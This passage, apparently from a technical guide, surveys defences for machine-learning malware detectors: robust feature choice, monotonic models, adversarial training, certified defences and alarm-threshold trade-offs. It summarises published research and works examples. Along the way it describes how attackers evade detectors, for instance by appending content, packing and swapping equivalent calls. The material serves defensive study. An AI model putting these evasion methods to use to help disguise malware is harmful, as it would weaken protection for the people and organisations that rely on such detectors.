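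| Neither add nor remove it | A reply from a server that someone else runs | Keep it |
| Add it but not remove it | The program imports a certain library | Keep it, but never let it lower the score |
| Remove it but not add it | A trusted company has signed the program | Reverse it to "not signed", then treat it like an import |
| Both | The address that the program contacts | Drop it |

Incer and colleagues applied this to about 200,000 features from VirusTotal, a service that scans files and runs them in a sandbox (an isolated test machine). They kept about half, including imports, file operations and changes to the Windows registry, and dropped the rest, including network addresses and the metadata in a program's header.

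Some features became usable after small changes. The original data had a separate feature for each packer, so an attacker who switched packers would turn one feature off and another on. Incer and colleagues merged these into a single feature, "uses a packer". They also merged the features for two ways of loading the same library, because an attacker can easily swap one for the other. They replaced counts with a series of thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files", which extra activity can turn on but not off.

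This sorting depends on who the attacker is. Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing an import requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its author may not have. The author has the source code and could rewrite the program.

Attackers can also obtain valid signatures. According to Microsoft, they have posed as registered businesses to get trusted signing certificates, and some versions of the LockerGoga ransomware carried valid signatures. Incer and colleagues counted only signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in their training data, and checked the list by hand. A certificate in an unknown company's name would not help an attacker against that feature, but a key stolen from a listed company would.

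The same exercise works for the company that wants to catch data theft. Padding can increase the number of bytes in a flow, but the attacker can't send less than the compressed size of the stolen files. The attacker can raise or lower the mean packet size, so the company should drop that feature or use the underlying counts. The byte count per flow is also unsafe if the attacker can split one transfer into many short flows. Total bytes sent per computer per day would be harder to reduce, although a patient attacker could spread the theft over weeks.

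### Features the malware needs

An expert who sorts features by hand can misjudge which ones a piece of malware needs to work. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) automated part of this sorting for PDFs. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone breaks the malicious function.

They worked mainly with SL2013, a kernel SVM whose features record which of 6,087 structural paths a PDF contains. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. To find the conserved paths, they deleted each object in a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behavior survived, the path to that object was not conserved. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a benign PDF and tested again. Because a path can be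 essential in one file and unnecessary in another, they discarded a path if the files where it was unnecessary outnumbered the files where it was essential by at least three to one.

Only eight of the 6,087 paths remained. Four involve JavaScript. Another is /Pages, which ordinary documents also need, so a conserved feature can be of little use in telling whether a file is malicious.

Tong and colleagues tested several detectors with EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. EvadeML uses the detector's score to guide its search and checks in a sandbox that the malware still works. The original SL2013 withstood the attack on 16 of 100 malicious files, while a version that used only the eight conserved features withstood it on all 100. But when set to flag 4% of benign files, that version still missed 11% of unaltered malware, making it too inaccurate for most uses.

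Standard statistical feature selection didn't find the same features. When a penalty on absolute weights reduced a linear model to eight features, only three were conserved, and the model was easy to evade. The model had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. This makes sense because attackers' laziness can produce a strong correlation. For example, malware authors may leave a PDF's author field blank, but they could easily fill it in.

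Conserved features were more useful as a limit on the simulated attacker. Tong and colleagues kept all 6,087 features and retrained SL2013 on altered feature vectors. With no restriction on the alterations, the retrained detector withstood EvadeML on 62 of 100 files. When the alterations could not change the eight conserved features, it withstood EvadeML on 87 files, and its AUROC stayed above 99.9%. For Hidost, a later version of SL2013 with 961 features, the same restriction raised the number of files withstood from 70 to 100.

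A feature extractor can still miss a function that malware needs. PDF allows keywords to be written in an alternative character code, which one detector's extractor didn't decode. Tong and colleagues rewrote a few keywords this way and evaded a classifier based on that detector's four conserved features every time. The scripts were still in the files, but the extractor no longer counted them. A detector retrained with all its features still caught 98% of these files.

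### A guarantee against additions

Many easy disguises only add content, such as the game strings in the Cylance bypass or unused functions in an Android app. These additions don't help an attacker evade a monotonic classifier, because adding content cannot lower its malware score.

Let z be a malicious file and z′ the same file after the attacker has added something. As before, φ turns a file into features and g turns features into a score, and the detector flags a file if its score is at least τ. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in x′ than in x. The guarantee needs two conditions:

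- Adding content lowers no feature: φ(z) ≤ φ(z′).
- Raising features never lowers the score: if x ≤ x′, then g(x) ≤ g(x′).

If the detector flagged the original file, then

τ ≤ g(φ(z)) ≤ g(φ(z′))

so it flags the altered file too. The same holds after any number of further additions. The argument doesn't limit how much the attacker adds or what the attacker knows. Against additions alone, the robust detection rate therefore equals the ordinary detection rate, and nobody has to run an attack to measure it.

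For a linear model with features that are never negative, the second condition means no weight may be negative. The toy PDF detector fails this condition because /Font and /Linearized have negative weights. Setting both weights to zero would make the detector monotonic. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) keeps weights non-negative by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step.

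A neural network is monotonic if all its weights are non-negative and each unit's output rises or stays level as its input rises, as a ReLU's does. No layer can then turn an increase into a decrease. For boosted trees, Incer and colleagues used an XGBoost setting that applies whenever a tree splits on a feature. The branch for higher values must lead to scores at least as high as those from the branch for lower values, and every later split must preserve this order.

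This doesn't apply directly to MalConv, because its inputs are byte codes. But MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response, and adding bytes can't lower that maximum. If the later layers have non-negative weights, appending bytes shouldn't lower the score.

Fleshman and colleagues nevertheless found that 0.6% of malicious files evaded their constrained MalConv after appending. The network fills unused input positions with a special end-of-file symbol. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat this symbol as a weak sign of malice. Appended bytes replaced some of these symbols and so removed evidence. Random bytes worked as well as optimized ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the symbol's contribution to zero.

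*Mal2GCN* (2021) cites further studies in which appended content evaded the non-negative MalConv. These results mean that one of the proof's conditions failed in practice, not that the proof is wrong. *Mal2GCN* constrains a different network, which classifies a program by the functions it calls. The paper reports that added code could still evade this network when only one of its two parts was constrained.

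Many EMBER features fail the condition because they are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding content. If a certain byte makes up 5% of a file, doubling the file's length with other bytes halves that share to 2.5%. The constraint therefore gave no protection in a test by Gimenez and colleagues, where 57 of 200 programs evaded a monotonic network trained on EMBER features, compared with 36 for an ordinary network.

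### What the attacker can still do

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who removes evidence. If the toy detector's constant is −2 and only /JavaScript has a weight, a file with two scripts scores 1. Deleting one script lowers the score to −0.5, and the file passes. This helps the attacker only if the exploit doesn't need that script, or if the attacker can rewrite the exploit to use only the other one.

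Substitution removes one feature and adds another, as when a program replaces a suspicious function call with an equivalent one. The rewritten PDF keywords are also substitutions. Incer and colleagues merged features to guard against the replacements they knew of, but any equivalent they didn't know of would require another fix.

Packing changes many features at once. Bettaieb and colleagues describe how the common packer UPX compresses a program, alters its section headers and makes it start with a decompression routine. A detector that reads the file without running it may then lose most of its evidence. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed files to dynamic analysis, which runs a program and records what it does.

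*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the constraint to such records. Each new line in the log can raise the score but never lower it, so harmless-looking activity can't offset earlier suspicious activity. This also suits a detector that watches programs as they run, because it never has to withdraw an alarm. But malware that recognizes the sandbox and stays inactive still avoids producing the evidence.

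The proof also doesn't cover malware that the detector missed from the start. An attacker whose new program already scores below the threshold doesn't need to disguise it.

### What the guarantee costs

A monotonic model can't use evidence that a file is harmless. Suppose the toy detector examines a benign PDF with one script, two fonts and one /Linearized keyword. The original weights give a score of −0.6, so the file passes. Setting the negative weights to zero raises the score to 1.0 and causes a false alarm. Changing the constant from −0.5 to −2 fixes this, but the detector then misses malware it used to catch, such as a file with one script and no other keywords.

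Incer and colleagues measured this loss in detection on 1.1 million programs. They trained detectors on scans made before each of five dates and tested them on the 40,000 scans that followed. On average, ordinary boosted trees with all the features detected 74.6% of malware at a 0.9% false-positive rate. Monotonic trees with the reduced features detected 61.9% at 1.0%. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the five dates. Because the monotonic trees also had half as many features, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the constraint.

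Fleshman and colleagues compared ordinary and non-negative versions of four detectors. Their attacker knew the whole model but could only add content.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary → non-negative | Detection rate, ordinary → non-negative | Evaded by additions, ordinary → non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% → 89.4% | 97.2% → 88.8% | 95.4% → 0.6% |
| Byte n-grams | 95.5% → 91.1% | 98.7% → 88.5% | 100% → 0% |
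| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5% → 82.6% | 99.3% → 82.0% | 100% → 0% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7% → 93.6% | 99.9% → 94.0% | 100% → 0% |

Evading the ordinary detectors took little effort. Adding 41 n-grams was enough for every malicious program, and seven or four well-chosen words were enough for every spam message, depending on the collection. (The 4.6% of files that didn't evade MalConv had scores that rounded to exactly 1, another case of gradient masking.)

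The constrained malware detectors did worse mostly by missing more malware, and the share of their alarms that were correct hardly changed. The constrained 2006 spam filter missed more spam, and a smaller share of its alarms were correct. If its test set had the same share of spam as the whole collection, it flagged about 15% of legitimate mail, which would make it useless. Legitimate mail probably contains many words that identify it as legitimate, and the constrained filter has to ignore them.

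As with detectors A and B, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the malware is disguised. The non-negative n-gram model catches more malware than the ordinary one when more than about 10% of malicious programs are successfully disguised by adding content. The same calculation with Incer and colleagues' average figures gives a threshold of about 17%.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with strictly non-negative weights, then relaxes the restriction to regain accuracy. A model with even a few negative weights may still be hard to evade, but there is no longer a proof that adding features to a file cannot lower its malware score.

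Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, report that the attacks they tested never evaded monotonic detectors, but that these detectors often lost a lot of accuracy on unaltered files. Their alternative uses a language encoder to turn the name of each feature, such as a permission or an imported function, into a list of numbers. The detector then takes the maximum at each position across all of a file's features. Adding a feature can never lower these maxima, so only the layers after them need a constraint. The encoder can also process feature names that didn't exist when the detector was trained, which an ordinary feature list would ignore.

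### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

Following the work of Incer and colleagues, Microsoft added monotonic logistic regression to the cloud service behind Defender's antivirus in late 2018. It had three monotonic models when it described the work shortly after the Cylance bypass. It says one of them "uniquely" blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month, which presumably means that no other model caught it.

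Microsoft acknowledges that its monotonic models detected less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it ran both. The monotonic models were useful against malware whose digital signatures or other harmless-looking content misled the ordinary models. Microsoft's account is good evidence that the method works at scale, but it gives no false-positive rate and comes from the company that sells the product.

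It is unclear whether Defender still uses these monotonic models. Microsoft's later documentation describes lightweight machine-learning models on the user's device and more advanced protection in the cloud, which is consistent with either possibility.

### Learning features that attacks can't lower

Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic model on suitably processed features. This is not very surprising, because the detector's own verdict could serve as the processed feature, and by assumption no allowed change can turn that verdict from malicious to benign. The result does suggest that monotonic models lose accuracy because of the features they receive, and that the loss is avoidable without giving up monotonicity.

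Their system, ERDALT, tries to learn better features from examples of attacks. For each example, it records the difference between the altered and the original feature vectors:

δ = φ(z′) − φ(z)

Suppose an attacker replaces a call to function A with an equivalent call to function B. The count of A falls by 1 and the count of B rises by 1, so an attacker who can also make the reverse swap can lower either count, but neither swap changes their sum. ERDALT's first layer, L, is linear and can form such sums. If a recorded attack changes the features by δ, training penalizes L whenever an entry of L(δ) is negative. A monotonic network then turns the output of L into a score.

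If an attacker makes several changes with differences δ₁, …, δₙ, linearity gives

L(φ(z′)) − L(φ(z)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

so the score can't fall. This is a proof only if the training examples include every difference the attacker can produce and the layer satisfies the condition for all of them. Otherwise the protection is empirical.

Gimenez and colleagues gave ERDALT and the alternatives 1,033 attack examples. They measured "robustness" with the same eight attacks on 200 detected programs, allowing 60 seconds per attack. Their results make sense only if robustness is the share of programs that no attack disguised, although their text defines it as the share that at least one attack disguised.

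| Features and defense | Model | AUROC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, no defense | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER, monotonic constraint only | Neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER, linear layer only | Neural network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| EMBER, ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked features | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
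| 40 hand-picked features | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER without features that recorded attacks lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotonic constraint raised robustness from 91% to 96% with the linear layer but reduced it without the layer. But a much simpler method beat ERDALT on both measures by dropping every feature that any recorded attack had lowered and training an ordinary random forest on the rest. A random forest trained on the hand-picked features also did better than ERDALT, though choosing those features took expert knowledge of Windows malware.

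These robustness figures cover only malware that the model detected before the attack. A detector that caught only ten files, and still caught them after the attack, would score 100%. Without detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, it's impossible to tell how much malware ERDALT would catch in use.

The sample is also small. If the true evasion rate were 1.5%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no evasions among 200 programs. The attacks ran only briefly, and they came from the same software package as the examples used for training. Only the monotonic models on the hand-picked features have a proof supporting their 100%, and it assumes the attacker can't lower any of the 40 features. The random forest's 100% could fall against a longer search or an unfamiliar kind of change.

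## Hardening a deep detector by training, and the cost in accuracy

A team can also keep a detector's features and architecture but change its training data. Adversarial training uses an attack to alter training files, repeats this as the model changes, and teaches the model to classify the altered files correctly. It held up in Athalye and colleagues' tests on images. It also stopped every attack that Gimenez and colleagues tried on ERDALT, but accuracy fell considerably. The size of that drop varies a great deal between detectors.

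### Training on the worst file the attack can find

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the total loss on the training files small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst allowed version of each file:

min over θ of Σ [ max over x′ in P(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

P(x) contains every version of x that the threat model allows. The inner maximization is an evasion attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the examples it produces. Mądry and colleagues used this formulation for images, and *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied it to malware with yes-or-no features.

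The toy PDF detector can illustrate one training step. Its weights are 1.5, −0.4 and −0.8, and its constant is −0.5. The malicious file has keyword counts (2, 1, 0), and the attacker may add three keywords to it.

1. Attack the file. The best choice is three /Linearized keywords, which lower the score from 2.1 to −0.3.
2. Compute the loss. A sigmoid turns −0.3 into a probability p of 0.43 that the file is malicious. The loss, −log p, is 0.85, compared with 0.12 for the unaltered file.
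3. Update the model. Each weight rises by the learning rate times (1 − p) times the altered file's count for that keyword. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.61, −0.34 and −0.63, and the constant becomes −0.44.

The altered file now scores 0.56, so the detector flags it. In the next step, the team attacks the new weights from scratch. Adversarial retraining is a simpler method in which the team generates altered files against a finished model and adds them to the training set.

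The same step shows where the cost comes from. A benign PDF with one script, two fonts and one /Linearized keyword scored −0.60 before the update and −0.14 after it. A second step on the malicious file takes the benign one to 0.15, which is a false alarm. Training therefore also includes unaltered files, and the benign ones among them pull the weights back. A common compromise is to minimize

λ · (loss on altered files) + (1 − λ) · (loss on unaltered files)

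with λ set to 0.5.

### Choosing the attack, the budget and the length of training

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, applied this method to MalConv, using Windows programs first seen in 2020. They started with a trained copy that detected 96.1% of malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate. They then trained it on batches of eight programs, four unaltered and four altered. Their three attacks use the model's gradient to choose among changes that should leave a program's behavior intact:

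- Replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones.
- Displacement moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- Appending adds bytes to the end of the file.

Displacement and appending could increase a file's size by 1%, 3% or 5%.

Altering the programs took most of the training time. In earlier work, a replacement attack took 4,424 seconds on average, so one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues stopped the attacks early, fixed slow code and ran more than 140 attacks in parallel, which cut one pass to between one and ten days.

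Stopping the training attacks early did little harm. The test attacks on the hardened detectors could make up to 200 rounds of changes to each of 100 malicious files. Displacement succeeded 90% of the time against the original detector, 30% after training on one-round attacks, and 9% after training on ten-round attacks. The training attacks did have to follow the gradient, since training on random displacements only reduced the success rate to 78%.

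Training with a larger budget sometimes made the detector worse. Training on files with 1% appended bytes cut the success rate of appending attacks from 84% to 30%, but it also lowered ordinary detection to 90.1%. When the training also included files with 3% and 5% appended bytes, ordinary detection fell to 17%. Appending attacks then succeeded 94% of the time, because files could so easily score below the detector's threshold.

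Most of the robustness came early in training, while accuracy took longer to recover. After 10,000 batches of displacement training, attacks succeeded 21% of the time and ordinary detection had fallen to 89.8%. After 55,000 batches, a full pass, attacks succeeded 14% of the time and detection had risen to 94.8%. A team that stops training as soon as the attack stops working may lose more detection than necessary.

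### Why resistance to one attack may not carry over

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a 2024 follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, compares the most robust detector from each kind of training. The table gives attack success rates, using the 5% budget for displacement and appending, and detection rates for unaltered malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

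| Training | Replacement | Displacement | Appending | Detection | Days of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| On replacement | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 |
| On displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 |
| On appending | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 |
| On all three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 |

Replacement training gave almost no protection against appended bytes, which is what the min-max formula would lead one to expect. The inner maximum should cover every allowed change, but an attack searches only some of them. If A is the part of P(x) that the attack searches, then

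max over A of L(θ, x′, y) ≤ max over P(x) of L(θ, x′, y)

Training against one attack can bring that attack's success rate close to zero while other attacks still succeed often. A replacement attack never adds bytes at the end of a file, so training against it gives the model no examples from which to learn to ignore them. Training against displacement attacks gave better protection against appending attacks, probably because both insert runs of bytes optimized to look benign.

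Training on all three attacks together made the detector more resistant to each of them, but files changed in other ways could still evade it. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues tested a detector trained this way against changes it had not trained on, including renamed and added sections. It labeled 49% of the altered files correctly, compared with 23% for the original detector.

GreedyBlock, the method in the table's last row, finds the blocks of bytes that most influence the score and overwrites them with bytes that raise the loss, whether or not the program still works. Only one of the eight files in each training batch is altered this way, and the network also uses dropout. The resulting detector kept its 96% detection rate, and no attack in the comparison succeeded more than 17% of the time.

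Some of that advantage may be luck, because Lucas and colleagues trained 375 versions with different settings and reported the one that did best against these attacks on the same 100 files. All three attacks also use gradients, so a search without gradients would be a useful check for gradient masking. Even so, the result is surprisingly good for a method that trains on broken programs.

### Valid apps or altered feature vectors?

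The current version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) concludes that training on altered files that still work protects accuracy but improves robustness only under some conditions. The paper used a framework called Rubik to test this on Android apps. Training only on working files seems sensible because real attackers need working malware.

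Rubik varies the data, the features, the classifier and the training settings, which include the attack, its budget and the share of altered apps. The experiments used two datasets, one with about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018 and one with about 323,000 from 2012 to 2018. Roughly 10% of each was malware. The experiments also used two feature sets. DREBIN's was reduced to 10,000 features, only a few of which appear in any one app, while RAMDA's has 379 and is much denser. The classifiers were a linear SVM, a decision tree and a deep network.

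Two of the training attacks, projected gradient descent and JSMA, edit feature vectors without checking that a matching app could exist. Both use gradients, but the model misclassifies JSMA's examples with less confidence. The other two, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, produce valid apps. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the model to search for workable changes that add influential benign features, while EvadeDroid uses only the model's output. Bostani and colleagues also used these two to test the hardened models, on 1,000 malicious apps that the models had detected before the attack. They trained over 1,000 models in more than six months, and testing every combination would have required nearly 27,000.

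The table shows each model's F1 score on unaltered apps from the smaller dataset. Training budgets ranged from 25 to 100 changed features but were the same within each row.

| Model and number of features | Ordinary training | Altered vectors (projected gradient descent) | Valid apps (PK-Greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, 10,000 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| Linear SVM, 10,000 | 86.1% | 72.6% | 85.1% |
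| Decision tree, 10,000 | 81.4% | 79.4% | 82.1% |
| Deep network, 379 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 82.6% |
| Linear SVM, 379 | 71.3% | 51.8% | 70.9% |
| Decision tree, 379 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 77.5% |

The deep network lost almost no accuracy with either kind of example, while the linear SVM lost a great deal when trained on altered vectors. This fits the toy example, in which changing a weight to catch one disguised file also changed the score of a benign one. A deep network has more capacity to score the two files differently. Bostani and colleagues recommend deep models for adversarial training, and advise against using it on linear models unless the budget is small or the examples are low-confidence. This seems to conflict with elShehaby and Matrawy's preference for a shallow flow detector, but their comparison gave the deep networks more inputs.

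Training on valid apps kept F1 scores high but sometimes gave very narrow protection. The gains reported here exclude any robustness the model had before hardening. With 10,000 features, a deep network trained on PK-Greedy's apps gained 63.6% against PK-Greedy and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same network trained on JSMA's altered vectors gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. With 379 features, training on EvadeDroid's apps protected the deep network well against both attacks.

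Bostani and colleagues explain this by comparing the features that mattered in training with those that mattered in the later attack. Protection carried over when the two sets overlapped, which is more likely when there are only a few hundred features. The confidence of the examples predicted protection poorly. In a comparison with projected gradient descent, 120 of the 240 models trained with JSMA were more robust.

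Valid apps are also slow to produce. Editing a feature vector took at most 0.09 seconds, while building an altered app took over 200 seconds. Precomputing how each code change affects the features cut that time to about one second, but training a deep network with PK-Greedy could still take 15 hours per pass through the data.

In Rubik, a simple linear SVM resisted evasion better than a deep network at some budgets, possibly in part because it flagged more apps of every kind. After training on 379 features with budgets of 50 to 60 changes, the SVM still caught 75% to 78% of the malware that PK-Greedy had altered, while the deep network caught 56% to 59%. But the SVM's F1 score was only about 51% at budgets on either side of that range. If a detector with an F1 score of 52% caught 90% of malware, nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and it would flag about 17% of benign apps. A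 detector that flags that many apps is hard to evade. Because Bostani and colleagues didn't fix the false-positive rate, their figures don't show how much this contributed to the SVM's robustness.

Small differences between Rubik's models may also mean little. The decision tree's robust accuracy was 58.1% with a training budget of 50 changes, 18.8% with 55, and 49.2% with 60. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seed to make their results reproducible, but this doesn't show how much a different seed would change them.

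### Training with a proof

An attack can only underestimate the inner maximum. Verifiable training uses an overestimate instead. If the model still flags a file under this overestimate, no allowed change to the file can evade detection.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, trained such a network on Hidost's yes-or-no features, which here covered 3,514 structural paths. The paths form a tree, and the attacker's budget is the number of main branches in which they may insert or delete content. Adding any number of pages counts as changing one branch, although it can switch on up to 1,195 features.

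For each malicious training file, they replaced every feature the attacker could change with the range from 0 to 1, then computed the range of values each layer of the network could produce. The output range includes every output an attacker could cause, and may be wider. Training minimized the ordinary loss plus the worst loss in that range, weighted equally.

An ordinary network with two hidden layers had 99.9% accuracy and a 0.07% false-positive rate. The hardened network had 99.74% accuracy and a 0.56% false-positive rate, and Chen and colleagues could verify that it resisted evasion on an average of 92.27% of the malicious test files across three kinds of allowed change. Accuracy fell only slightly, but false positives rose about eightfold, from about two to about 15 among the 2,698 benign test files. Because these counts are so small, the exact ratio is uncertain.

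Almost all of the hardened network's errors were false positives. Chen and colleagues applied the worst-case loss only to malicious files, which pushes scores toward "malicious". In the MalConv experiments, the drop in accuracy appears as missed malware instead, because the threshold was reset to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%.

Networks trained against wider budgets had higher false-positive rates. The rate was 2.3% for a network trained to withstand insertions in all but one of the 42 branches, and 1.93% for one trained for insertions anywhere, about the same as monotonic boosted trees on the same data. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier attempts at adversarial training, one on PDFs and one on Android apps, that raised false-positive rates to as much as 85% and 67%, respectively. They attribute those rates to training on malware altered without a proper budget, which ends up looking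 like a benign file.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who exceed the budget, but the training still made evasion harder for them. Against a gradient attack with no limit on its changes, the hardened network's robust accuracy was 7% higher than any baseline model's. An improved version of EvadeML needed up to 21 times as many changes to evade the hardened network as to evade the baselines. When Chen and colleagues adapted that attack to their defense, it needed up to 3.7 times as many. The 3.7 figure is the better guide to what a determined attacker would face.

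### Voting over random copies

Another kind of certificate needs no analysis of the network's layers. *RS-Del* (2023) makes many copies of a file, deletes random bytes from each, classifies every copy and combines the results. In the simplest version, the detector flags the file if at least half of the copies look malicious. The certificate covers attacks that insert, delete or overwrite up to a certain number of bytes.

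Suppose we make random copies of a file by deleting each byte with probability q, and let m be the share of the original file's copies that look malicious. If an attacker inserts r bytes, a random copy of the altered file loses all of them with probability qʳ. The remaining bytes are then a random copy of the original file, so the share of the altered file's copies that look malicious is at least m · qʳ.

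Overwriting r bytes requires a second step. Let s be the share of malicious-looking copies for the bytes that the two files have in common. A copy of either file loses all r differing bytes with probability qʳ, and what remains is a random copy of the common bytes. This gives

m ≤ qʳ · s + (1 − qʳ)

m′ ≥ qʳ · s

where m′ is the share for the altered file. Combining the two lines gives m′ ≥ m − (1 − qʳ). The same bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and overwritten bytes, so the file stays flagged as long as

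m − (1 − qʳ) ≥ ½

Even if every copy is classified as malicious, r changed bytes can be certified only if qʳ is at least one half, where q is the chance of deleting each byte. Deleting 90% of the bytes therefore certifies up to 6 changed bytes, and deleting 99% certifies up to 68. But at 99%, the classifier has to judge a 300,000-byte program from about 3,000 scattered bytes, which may lower its accuracy. Even mild random removal can do so sharply. When Lucas and colleagues tried an uncertified defense that hides 25% of a program's executable bytes, the success of displacement attacks fell from 86% to 65%, but ordinary detection fell from 96% to 56%.

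The vote also takes computing time. The detector can't classify every possible copy, so it has to estimate m from a sample. If the classifier labels all 1,000 random copies malicious, m is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify 68 bytes at 99% deletion. Each copy is short, but the classifier has to run 1,000 times for one file.

*RS-Del* compares deletion with an older method, randomized ablation, which hides bytes without removing them. Ablation's certificate covers only overwritten bytes, while deletion's also covers inserted and deleted ones. One byte inserted near the start of a program shifts everything after it, which would count under ablation as a change to most of the file. *RS-Del* reports that, at equal rates of deletion and ablation, deletion certified more correct decisions at every budget.

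The certified changes are still far smaller than those in many real attacks. To cover the 10,000 bytes that Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended to malware, each copy could keep only about one byte in 14,000, or roughly 24 bytes of an average program in their test. A monotonic detector is much better suited to defending against that attack, but it doesn't cover small edits to existing code, as deletion certificates do.

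## Setting the alarm threshold and combining detectors

Lucas and colleagues tested their hardened versions of MalConv at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even at that low rate, more than half of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. The 999,000 benign files would produce 999 false alarms a day, while a detector that catches 95% of the malware would raise 950 correct ones.

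### False alarms when malware is rare

Let π be the share of files that are malicious (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are correct = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

If 0.1% of files are malicious (π = 0.001) and a detector catches 95% of them (D = 0.95) with a false-positive rate of 0.1% (F = 0.001), 49% of its alarms are correct. Catching every malicious file would raise that share only to 50%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 90%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such a system can do. Under his assumptions, that rate has to be on the order of 1 in 100,000. If only 20 of a million events were malicious, even that rate would give 10 false alarms for at most 20 correct ones.

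Test sets often hide the problem because they contain too much malware. At a base rate of 10%, which is common in Android research, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A team that expects this in practice will find that a larger share of alarms are false, and its analysts may stop reading them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the system useless.

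### What a lower threshold catches

If the alarm threshold is lower, an attacker has to reduce a file's score further to avoid detection. The classifier therefore catches some altered files it would have missed, but it also flags more benign files.

In the invented example below, benign files score 0 on average and unaltered malware scores 5. An attack lowers a malicious file's score by 3. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

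| Threshold | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Ordinary malware caught | Altered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 4% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 999 | 97% | 14% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9,990 | 99.6% | 37% |

Moving from the second row to the third hardly affects detection of ordinary malware, most of which already scored well above the threshold. It catches far more altered malware, because many of those files scored just below 3.09. If a tenth of the 1,000 malicious files are altered, the lower threshold catches about 45 more malicious files in total and adds 8,991 false alarms. That is about 200 false alarms for each extra catch, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a malicious file does more than 200 times as much harm as a false alarm.

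The gain also may not last, because the table assumes that every attack lowers the score by exactly 3. An attacker who can keep altering a file until it passes needs to lower its score by only another 0.76 to get past the new threshold.

### A break-even calculation

The team can also keep the false-positive rate fixed and change the detector. Give detectors A and B new invented figures, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A catches 99% of ordinary malware and 20% of altered malware. B catches 95% and 90%. If a share q of all malware is altered, then

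A catches 0.99(1 − q) + 0.20q = 0.99 − 0.79q

B catches 0.95(1 − q) + 0.90q = 0.95 − 0.05q

A and B catch the same number of malicious files when 0.04 = 0.74q, or q = 5.4%. B catches more when the altered share is higher than that. If none of the day's 1,000 malicious files are altered, A misses 10 and B misses 50. If 20% are altered, A misses 168 and B misses 60.

In general, let a be A's lead on ordinary malware and b be B's lead on altered malware. The break-even share is a / (a + b), here 4 / (4 + 70). It moves a lot with the inputs:

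| Change to the example | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4% |
| B catches 98% of ordinary malware instead of 95% | 1.4% |
| B catches 90% of ordinary malware | 11.4% |
| B catches 60% of altered malware instead of 90% | 9.1% |
| B catches 30% of altered malware | 28.6% |
| Missing an altered file costs five times as much as missing an ordinary one | 1.1% |

B's 90% is the least certain input, because a better attack than the one tested might reduce it to 30%. The last row matters for a company that worries about targeted attacks, since attackers who disguise their malware may also do more damage with it.

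The calculation treats q, the share of malware that is altered, as fixed, but attackers choose whether to alter their files. Altering a file raises its chance of passing A from 1% to 80%, so almost anyone who knows how will do it. It raises the chance of passing B from 5% to 10%, which may not be worth the effort. The team should therefore evaluate each detector at the value of q expected if that detector were in use. If half of all malware were altered under A and 5% under B, A would catch 59.5% and B about 94.8%.

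Once B is in use, attackers may also look for a different attack that works against B in particular, and B's 90% applies only to the attacks in the test. If they found one that brought B's detection of altered malware below A's 20%, B would be worse than A at any q.
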